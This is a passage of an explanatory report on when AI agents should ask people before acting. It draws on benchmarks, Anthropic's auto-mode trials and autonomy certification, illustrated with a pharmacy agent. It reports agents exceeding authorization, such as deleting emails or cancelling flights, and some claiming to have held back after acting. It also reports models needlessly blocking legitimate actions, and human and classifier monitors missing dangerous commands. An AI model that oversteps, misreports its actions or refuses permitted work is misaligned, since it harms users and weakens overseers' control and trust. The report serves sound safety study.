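On a safety scale from 0 to 3, the option to quit alone raised the average score by 0.17, and the explicit orders raised it by 0.40. On the same scale, helpfulness fell by 0.01 and 0.03 respectively. With the explicit orders, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o also became much safer, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. The three Llama models rarely quit and gained little.

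The small average drop in helpfulness is less reassuring than it looks, because helpfulness averaged only 1.0 before the change and had little room to fall. All the tasks left out something important, and the simulation made trouble more likely, so the experiment could not show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon a clear and harmless task.

### Agents that overstep and agents that stop too late

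In tests of whole tasks, agents often overstep even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built the AuthorizationBench test from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. In one example, a user asks for suggestions about which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent deletes some of them itself, although only promotional ones.

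The researchers expanded the cases into 286 tasks and ran four models on them at two levels of reasoning effort, in three kinds of agent software. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. These are probably underestimates for such tasks, because the test counts only the unauthorized actions that its designers listed in advance. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in their surroundings (17.6%), so defences against attackers would miss much of the problem.

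Agents consulted the user before finishing in 32% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the field of work. But the tasks that prompt questions may differ from the others, so the difference does not prove that asking prevented overstepping. The simulated user was also always available and refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed, whereas real users may be away or approve things carelessly.

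AuthorizationBench cannot show whether an agent asks too often. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether an agent stops unnecessarily and whether it acts when it should have stopped. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task that the agent should complete and a nearly identical one that it should decline or question, for instance because two records conflict. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right.

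On average, the models passed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and 59% of those they should have declined. The gap somewhat overstates their recklessness, because in about 18% of the runs where an agent should have declined, it withheld the critical action but didn't say it was stopping. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user learns nothing. The most troubling failures were the 2.6% of these runs in which the agent acted and then said it had held back. Several models cancelled a flight before checking whether the replacement could be booked, leaving the traveller with neither flight.

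In 74% of failures where the warning sign emerged during the task, the agent had already received it in a tool's output and carried on. The same gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it appears with missing facts. In DelegationBench, all ten models asked for the missing fact in every one of 600 trials when they only had to judge an action. In *AgentAbstain*, models that could do the fully specified version of a task declined or questioned the version with a missing detail only 37–76% of the time. This comparison is rough because the models and scenarios differ, but it agrees with the earlier ones.

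### Too little or too much

Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They described 106 moments when an agent was about to act and had models decide whether to allow the action or hold it for review. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models held 28.1% of the legitimate actions and allowed only 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

Many of the scenarios come from public scandals. In one, an agency is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that its own legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations held the notices. A companion scenario has a single debt notice, with signed confirmation that it is lawful, accurate and procedurally fair, and 24 of the 30 still held it.

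| Test | What the model did | Too little caution | Too much caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serdar and Mertayak | Judged proposals with full evidence | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| Pochampally | Judged proposals with loose instructions | 20–59% | 19–29% |
| Liu and colleagues | Carried out tasks | 41%, including silent stops | At most 19%, including failures of skill |
| Zhang and colleagues | Carried out tasks | 19.2% | Not measured |

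Differences between models cannot explain why the first two rows differ. Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on both benchmarks and held back needlessly at about the same rate, 21% in DelegationBench and 20–24% in SteerBench-Work. But it acted when it should not have in 40% of cases in DelegationBench and 2% in SteerBench-Work. About half of the unsafe cases in SteerBench-Work are based on well-known disasters, and most of the rest are control cases that the models almost always got right. The unsafe cases in DelegationBench are everyday requests where at least two of the three students thought the agent should not simply go ahead.

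The models' instructions also matter. Serdar and Mertayak told every model that it was a "steering policy" and listed external, sensitive and costly actions among those that might need a human. A debt notice is arguably all three, so a model that held it for a human may have been following its instructions. The agents in AuthorizationBench were given a job to finish but no such list.

The 28.1% figure also depends partly on details of the test. It falls to 19.4% without the 17 scenarios in which the test software automatically added a warning flag, and rises to 41.1% if the correct answers come from a majority of three independent raters instead of the test's owners. The rate of unsafe approvals stays near 1% in both versions. No one checked whether the legitimate cases were as easy to judge as the unsafe ones.

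Whether models ask too much depends on how common unsafe actions are, so even an accurate figure would not settle it. Suppose a needless question costs $5 and an unsafe action $1,000. If half of 1,000 proposals are unsafe, as in *SteerBench-Work*, these error rates lead to about $700 of needless questions and $5,000 of harm, so the reviewer would have to be more cautious for the harm to be the smaller cost. If only one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the needless questions cost about $1,400 and the expected harm is $10. Most office work is closer to the second case, where a reviewer like this would waste a lot of time.

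Both complaints can therefore be true. An agent working on a loosely worded task tends to ask too little, while a model reviewing an alarming but well-documented proposal tends to hold it unnecessarily. More reasoning does not reliably fix either problem. With more reasoning, overstepping in AuthorizationBench was still 19%, and in *SteerBench-Work* needless holds doubled for Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell by nearly half for GPT-5.4 nano.

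### Whose judgment counts as right

Every measure of whether a model asks too often or too rarely depends on someone's judgment of when it should ask. In DelegationBench, three students made that judgment, and they agreed only moderately. Claude Sonnet 5 matched one student 78% of the time and another 53%, although the models ranked in nearly the same order whichever student they were compared with. In AuthorizationBench, two people reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks, and in AgentAbstain, three people reviewed 100 of the 263 pairs. The reviewers considered nearly all of them well designed. But all of these tests use artificial tasks, so they cannot show how often an agent would face such choices in a real office.

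Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) support the choice of features in DelegationBench. The practitioners gave agents permission based on scope, risk, the task and the environment, and cared whether they could undo an action. They also wanted to be able to work out afterwards what the agent had done, a feature that DelegationBench does not vary.

### Whether caution rises with the stakes

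An agent that followed the asking threshold would ask more readily as the possible loss grew. Some models do this when they judge proposals. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators most often, but how often it acted did not change with the stakes in any of the 12 stakes pairs.

Agents show less sign of such an adjustment when they act. Across 91 matched pairs in AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorized action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be chance. In *AgentAbstain*, agents refused or questioned 63% of the flawed tasks that would change something and 62% of those that only called for a report. Neither comparison is an exact measure of stakes, because an agent should respect its authority even when overstepping is harmless, and a wrong report can do more damage than a wrong calendar entry. Still, an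 agent that became much more careful as the danger grew should have shown a larger difference in at least one of them.

A pharmacy that wants its agent to ask more questions about insulin than about saline should therefore say so in the agent's instructions. It should then test the agent on orders the agent has to place itself, because asking its opinion of someone else's proposed orders may make it look more careful than it is.

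## What a human or automated check adds

A pharmacy can tell its agent to ask about every insulin order, but asking prevents harm only if the person or program checking the orders catches the wrong ones. In the asking threshold, c / (L(1 − e)), the term 1 − e is the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the checker stops.

### A trial with 1,053 testers

Claude Code used to, by default, ask its user to approve actions. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have started in auto mode, where an AI classifier reviews risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial that compared the classifier with people.

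A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
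|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers did worse as their sessions went on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If asking costs $5 and a wrong action costs $100, the catch rates give these thresholds:

| Checker | Catch rate | Asking threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | About 17% | About 29% |
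| Testers overall | 13.6% | About 37% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | About 100% |
| Classifier | 89% | About 5.6% |

By these figures, an agent whose user has already answered 50 prompts would gain nothing by asking again, even if it were certain to be wrong. The classifier's threshold should be much lower than 5.6%, because an automated check costs cents. At two cents per check, the threshold would be about 0.02%, so a designer can afford to have a classifier review almost everything.

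The trial has several weaknesses. Anthropic was assessing its own product. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so they may have been less careful than at work. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the people who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Because every planted command was clearly dangerous, the trial could not show how the classifier handles subtle or harmless ones. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap of 800 commands to 6, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a pharmacist would catch a wrong insulin order.

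Anthropic also audited real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The audit is much weaker evidence than the trial. The people in it were working on their own projects, but they also chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Looking only at flagged sessions could also mislead, because auto mode would look safer if it set off more false alarms. Ten harmful sessions are 5% of 200 flagged sessions but only 2.5% of 400.

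### Why attention falls

People who approve permission prompts without reading them are nearly always right. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, they are right 99.9% of the time, and they get back to work sooner. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

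Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

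Asking about more actions can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the agent asked about all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The reviewer's assumed reliability is generous, given that Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

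### Needless blocks and missed dangers

A classifier could catch every dangerous action by blocking everything, so its catch rate means little without its rate of needless blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for an earlier version of the classifier. In a sample of 10,000 actions that the company's employees had run, a fast first stage, told to err toward blocking, flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A second stage reconsidered the flagged actions more carefully and cut the rate of needless blocks to 0.4%.

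The second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorized. With so few cases, the true rate with the second stage could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not consented to overwriting the project's history.

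Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, this classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and block 40 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be needless. If a person had to review every block, they would soon learn to override them. In auto mode, Claude receives the block and the reason for it and usually finds a safer way to continue, so a needless block leads to little more than a retry. The user takes over approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

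Other developers have built similar systems. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in which a second agent reviews any action that would cross the boundary of a restricted workspace. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes another for the coding tool Cursor, whose classifier is more lenient when the stakes are lower. The Cursor system blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures show that the system is convenient, but they don't establish that it is safe, because Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of unsafe actions it catches.

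Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left a task's scope or risk unclear. Among the actions it reviewed, its classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and needlessly blocked 31.9% of the rest. Ordinary work contains fewer such requests, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation may meet many.

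Better information can reduce both kinds of error. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and the same command, but in one of them the program that the command runs also destroys a file it should leave alone. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell the two apart. Their system runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows an AI reviewer what changed, and undoes everything if the reviewer objects.

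| What the AI reviewer had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks with a needless block |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with their own system. Their system works only where a trial run is possible. A pharmacy could test an order on a copy of its stock database and find that the order would empty the budget, but the copy couldn't show how patients would react to a substitute drug.

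### One person and many agents

A pharmacist who supervises several agents can answer only one at a time, so each question delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this situation. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search the records for that information, work on other parts of its task or wait, and it can also submit a question. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. The aim is to minimize the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

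Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. For an agent with no other work left, two thresholds on the number of failed searches determine when it should submit its question and when it should stop searching while it waits for a reply.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. Each search costs 10 cents, each period of delay costs $1, and a reply from the person costs $1. The person is available half the time, so the average wait is two periods. An agent that finds the answer while waiting therefore saves $3 on average, $2 in delay and $1 for the reply.

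| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Average saving from the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 90 cents |
| 1 | 21% | 64 cents |
| 2 | 14% | 41 cents |
| 3 | 8% | 24 cents |
| 4 | 4% | 13 cents |
| 5 | 2% | 7 cents |

An agent that has already asked a person should therefore stop searching after five failures, because another search would cost more than it saves. How long an agent should search before asking depends on what the interruption costs. It should ask at once if the cost is $1.50 or less, after one failed search if it is $3, after three if it is $8, and after six if it is $60. The sixth search is worthwhile in the last case because finding the answer would save the $60.

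An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, since it can do that work while it waits for an answer. In one of the paper's examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has an extra unit of work. An agent that asks few questions is therefore not always well designed.

The best order for answering agents' questions depends on the whole set of tasks. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer is probably not there. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task. A rule that scores each task separately cannot produce both orders. The paper proposes a policy that estimates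 how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18–31% below that of three simpler rules, such as always asking.

The model assumes that every answer is correct. If people grow less careful with each request, as in Anthropic's trial, each question also makes later answers less reliable, so the model understates the downside of asking. However, the questions in the model are about facts, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, which people can't provide by just clicking "approve".

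### Plans, limits and the gravest actions

An agent can take up less of people's attention by asking fewer, larger questions. A pharmacist, for example, could approve one plan for the week instead of 40 orders. Claude Code users reject only 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. They probably read plans more carefully, but the rejection rate doesn't show how many dangerous plans they catch. They may reject a plan because they prefer another method, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous plans to see how many they would notice. The agent may also depart from an approved plan, so its later actions still need checking.

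Setting limits in advance could avoid many questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or denied every action, and another decided only on the actions that an AI reviewer passed to them. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

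| Group | Prompts per person | Share of unrequested actions that did not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Had an AI reviewer | 10 | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because most of them left the decision for later. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The "never" rules stopped every action they covered. A limit set in advance therefore protects people only if it settles the decision. Anthropic has built some limits of this kind into auto mode. For example, the classifier should never approve sending private code or passwords outside the company, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

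Yan's AI reviewer flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people then approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveler might welcome an offer of $12 insurance. Still, a human check after an automated one can let through actions that the automated check caught.

Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. Each participant saw at most 18 prompts, all in plain language, and in every group more than a third of the prompts were about something the user had not requested. The actions were also quite different from dangerous commands, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these features helped.

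Another design uses a classifier for routine review and human reviewers for only the most serious actions. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Anthropic likewise recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Although people caught little in the trial, they can supplement the classifier instead of replacing it. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, an increase of 0.6% of the total. At $5 per question, asking a person is worthwhile only if the probability of error times the loss exceeds about $880, as with a 1% chance of losing $88,000. If a more careful reviewer caught half of what the classifier missed, this threshold would fall to about $90.

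The design therefore depends on keeping reviewers careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and not letting them review work if they benefit from its approval. It also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. A pharmacy that did this with harmless test orders could measure its pharmacists' catch rate and use it to set the asking threshold. Prompts should also show what an action would change and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends, whether anyone could undo it.

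### Blind spots that the checker shares

An automated checker may be wrong in the same cases as the agent, especially if both are language models with similar training. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In tests on 15 open-weight models, with simple classifiers reading each model's internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies these correlations, with invented error rates, to an agent that is wrong 10% of the time.

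| Checker | Share of the agent's errors that it misses |
|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time, errors unrelated to the agent's | 10% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, different family | 33% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, same family | 42% |
| Wrong 5% of the time, same family | 29% |

Even a checker from a different family misses three times as many errors as one whose errors are unrelated to the agent's. In this example, a more accurate checker from the same family is the better choice. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families made little or no difference to shared error (8.9%, compared with 9.8% or 8.4% within families, depending on the method), because the models' accuracy varied so much. The exact figures may not carry over to agents, because the models judged written claims, not actions. The problem may be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines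 AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Shared training is most likely to matter in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewer in Codex, warns that the reviewer can make mistakes, especially in unusual contexts. A developer can make the checker less dependent on the agent by giving it different information. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from its classifier so that they cannot influence its decision, and the reports in Wu and colleagues' system contain facts rather than either model's guesses. But if both models wrongly classify a substitute drug as safe, even a perfectly accurate report of the order will not correct the error.

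People may also miss what a classifier misses. Testers in Anthropic's trial blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, so some commands seem to have been hard for both to judge. A pharmacist who only rereads the agent's proposal may therefore add little compared with one who finds information that neither model has.

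## Setting an agent's level of autonomy and changing it over time

A pharmacy's managers have to decide how much a new agent may do alone before they have seen it work. Later, they have to decide whether its record justifies letting it do more.

### Five levels by the user's role

Feng and colleagues define their five levels of autonomy by what the user does while the agent works.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | How the user can intervene |
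|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | Controls everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions and gives feedback | Pauses the agent or requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Approves or rejects |
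| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log | Uses an emergency off-switch |

They illustrate the levels with an agent asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 2, the user might leave the reading to the agent and do the data analysis personally. At level 3, the agent plans the work and asks which areas of the literature to explore further. At level 4, it chooses a format and asks only whether that format is acceptable. At level 5, it delivers a finished report.

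Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in what the agent asks of the user. A consultant (level 3) supplies knowledge and preferences, while an approver (level 4) mostly says yes or no. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention, and the trial of permission prompts in Claude Code suggests that they often do.

A designer can also limit an agent's tools. Feng and colleagues use "agency" to mean an agent's capacity to act, and treat it as separate from autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unattended. The pharmacy could therefore give its agent a lot of autonomy over stock orders but no tool for changing patients' records.

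### Levels for the four pharmacy tasks

One level would not suit all of the agent's work. These settings would be reasonable:

| Task | Level | When a pharmacist is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder saline, with plenty in reserve | 4 | When an order is more than 10% away from the amount a pharmacist last approved |
| Sort stock records that arrive in a new file format | 5, on a copy | Before anyone relies on the sorted records |
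| Refill insulin | 4 | At every order to begin with, and later only when something has changed |
| Pick a substitute in the first shortage of a drug | 1 for the choice, 2 for the search | Throughout |

A single mistake with saline would do little harm, but at level 5 small errors could build up without anyone having to approve them. The file sorting gets the highest level, even though the format is new, because the agent works on a copy and its mistakes can't affect anything else. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 probably outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they make an exception for closed environments like this one.

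The agent has the same level of autonomy for insulin as for saline, but a much longer list of insulin actions needs approval. To keep people from approving orders without checking them, a simple program could later hold for approval only the orders whose drug, strength, form or supplier has changed.

For the substitute drug, setting the agent to level 1 follows Feng and colleagues' advice on high-stakes expert work. However, a level 1 agent waits for instructions, and in a shortage it could usefully be checking a dozen suppliers at once. At level 2, the agent can do this while the pharmacist works on something else and remains free to take over.

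An agent's level of autonomy sometimes has to drop in the middle of a task. An insulin refill, for example, becomes a shortage if the supplier cannot deliver. The ordering software can lower the level whenever the usual product is unavailable, so the agent doesn't have to recognize that anything is unusual.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A government agency, nonprofit or company could issue it.

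To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. The issuer would then run its own private tests. Other developers and agents could use the certificate to help predict how the agent will behave when they work with it. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it, although renewal after a minor change could be quick.

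They also suggest a test for finding an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, a person helps a little more in each round until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test fits poorly with their argument that autonomy is separate from capability, because an agent that needs little help is simply a capable one. The test could also miss the most serious errors. An agent that succeeds at 99% of its tasks might pass at level 5 even if its failures on the other 1% would injure someone. The test would be more useful as a lower limit on how much help an agent needs, with further supervision added according to the stakes.

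A certificate also cannot guarantee that the supervision works. Feng and colleagues compare two agents trying to earn money, one at level 5 and one at level 4 that needs only a simple approval. If the user always approves, the risks are similar. A useful certificate would have to list tasks separately, because a single maximum level for all the pharmacy's work would be too high for drug shortages or too low for sorting files.

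### What a clean record proves

Suppose a pharmacist checks every order the agent proposes and finds no mistakes in the first n. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the orders are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

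The bound also shows how long a clean record has to be before the agent's failure rate is likely to be below the asking threshold. The table again assumes that a question costs $5 and the pharmacist catches every error. It also assumes 40 orders a week.

| Loss if wrong | Asking threshold | Clean orders needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | 60 | Under 2 weeks |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 600 | 15 weeks |
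| $100,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 | 29 years |

One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the last row would then require about 95,000 orders.

A designer could accept less certainty. If they started out thinking every failure rate equally likely, they would estimate the rate at 1/(n + 2) after n clean orders. By that estimate, 20,000 orders would be enough for the $100,000 decision, but collecting them would still take almost ten years. A single pharmacy can use this method to justify giving its agent more autonomy over saline, but can hardly do so for its most dangerous orders.

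A thousand pharmacies using the same agent could collect 60,000 orders in less than two weeks. But the orders might not be independent. If they consisted of 200 kinds of order, each repeated 300 times, and the agent always handled a given kind the same way, the record would provide little more evidence than 200 independent orders would. The bound would then be about 1.5%, 300 times the target.

An agent's record can also look clean because nobody noticed its failures. If the pharmacist caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did in Anthropic's trial, 60,000 apparently clean orders would rule out only failure rates above about 0.04%, more than seven times the target. The pharmacy should therefore plant errors and measure how many its pharmacists catch before it counts their approvals as evidence.

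### Where the record stops

The 3/n bound applies only to the mix of work that produced the record. If one order in 1,000 involves a shortage, 60,000 orders include about 60 shortages. A clean record on those 60 rules out only failure rates above 5% in shortages, which is a thousand times the bound for all orders. If the record contains no shortages, it could be perfect even for an agent that would mishandle every shortage.

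Asking for help can make an agent's record misleading in a similar way. If an agent passes all the hard orders to a pharmacist, its record covers only easy ones. That record supports letting the agent continue to handle easy orders alone, but not hard ones.

The same caution applies when the developer replaces the model or gives it a new tool. Strictly, the count starts again at zero. The pharmacy could shorten the wait by running the new model on stored orders and comparing its choices with the pharmacists'. This would quickly reveal many faults without putting anyone at risk, but it could not test how the agent handles situations missing from those orders.

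### Operating limits in automated driving

Carmakers and regulators face the same difficulty, and they deal with it partly by restricting where and when a car may drive itself. In its standard J3016, the engineering association SAE International uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. At level 3 of the standard, the car drives itself within those conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over. Only level 5 cars are not limited to a particular set of conditions.

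A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, shows how a system's autonomy can be expanded over time. It first allowed cars to drive themselves at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A car approaching its limits has to signal the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop. In 2022, regulators raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, which let cars drive themselves in more situations while hardly changing the driver's role.

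The pharmacy can expand its agent's autonomy in the same way. The agent could begin with ten products from two suppliers, and the pharmacy could add products as its track record grows. Outside those limits, the agent would ask first and keep the existing order if it got no answer.

Fixed limits have an advantage over novelty detectors, because a car can measure its speed and location without having to detect that a situation is unfamiliar. Many of the pharmacy's limits are just as easy to check, including the product, the quantity and whether the usual supplier has stock. But fixed limits miss changes that nobody thought to measure. A car can be below the speed limit on an approved road and still encounter something new to it, and a familiar product code may belong to tablets that the manufacturer has reformulated without announcing it. Stopping is also a better fallback for a car than for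 a pharmacy that is running out of a drug.

Driving also shows how long it takes to prove that severe accidents are rare. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n bound, a self-driving car would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. Developers can get earlier evidence by counting minor crashes, which are much more common. The pharmacy could likewise count the orders that a pharmacist had to correct before they went out. This works if minor and severe errors have the same causes, which is plausible for typing mistakes but less so for a new drug interaction.

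### Lowering the level again

An agent that has earned more autonomy can get worse, for instance because suppliers change their products. Spot checks can reveal this, but slowly. Suppose the agent's error rate rises to 1% and a pharmacist checks one order in 20. At 40 orders a week, the pharmacist would take about 50 weeks on average to check a bad order, and by then about 20 bad orders would have gone out. Checking every order would shorten this to two or three weeks.

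Spot checks are therefore a poor way to catch problems caused by changes the pharmacy already knows about. When there is a new supplier, a new product code or an update to the model, the pharmacy should immediately lower the agent's level of autonomy for the affected orders, and the agent can then earn it back. If the change turns out to be harmless, the agent will have asked some extra questions. Those are worth asking for insulin, but for saline the pharmacy could simply continue the spot checks.

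### How people change autonomy in practice

Most users do not calculate bounds. Anthropic's February 2026 field study shows how they adjusted the autonomy of Claude Code as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.)

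Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but other factors could explain part of it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approvals. The experienced group is also unusual because it includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day.

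Users who interrupt often are not necessarily preventing harm. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The study does not report how many interruptions stopped something dangerous. Even a user who has had 750 sessions without a serious accident can rule out only accident rates above 0.4% per session.

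Claude also limited its own autonomy. It stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. These are the main reasons it stopped:

| Reason Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
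| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops suit a user who acts as a consultant better than one who only approves. The rise in questions suggests that Claude can partly recognize when it is uncertain, but as Anthropic says, Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask some unnecessary questions.

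The study's other dataset, the sample of nearly a million actions from Anthropic's public interface, covers many more products. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67%), which are harder to get right, than for minimal ones (87%), partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

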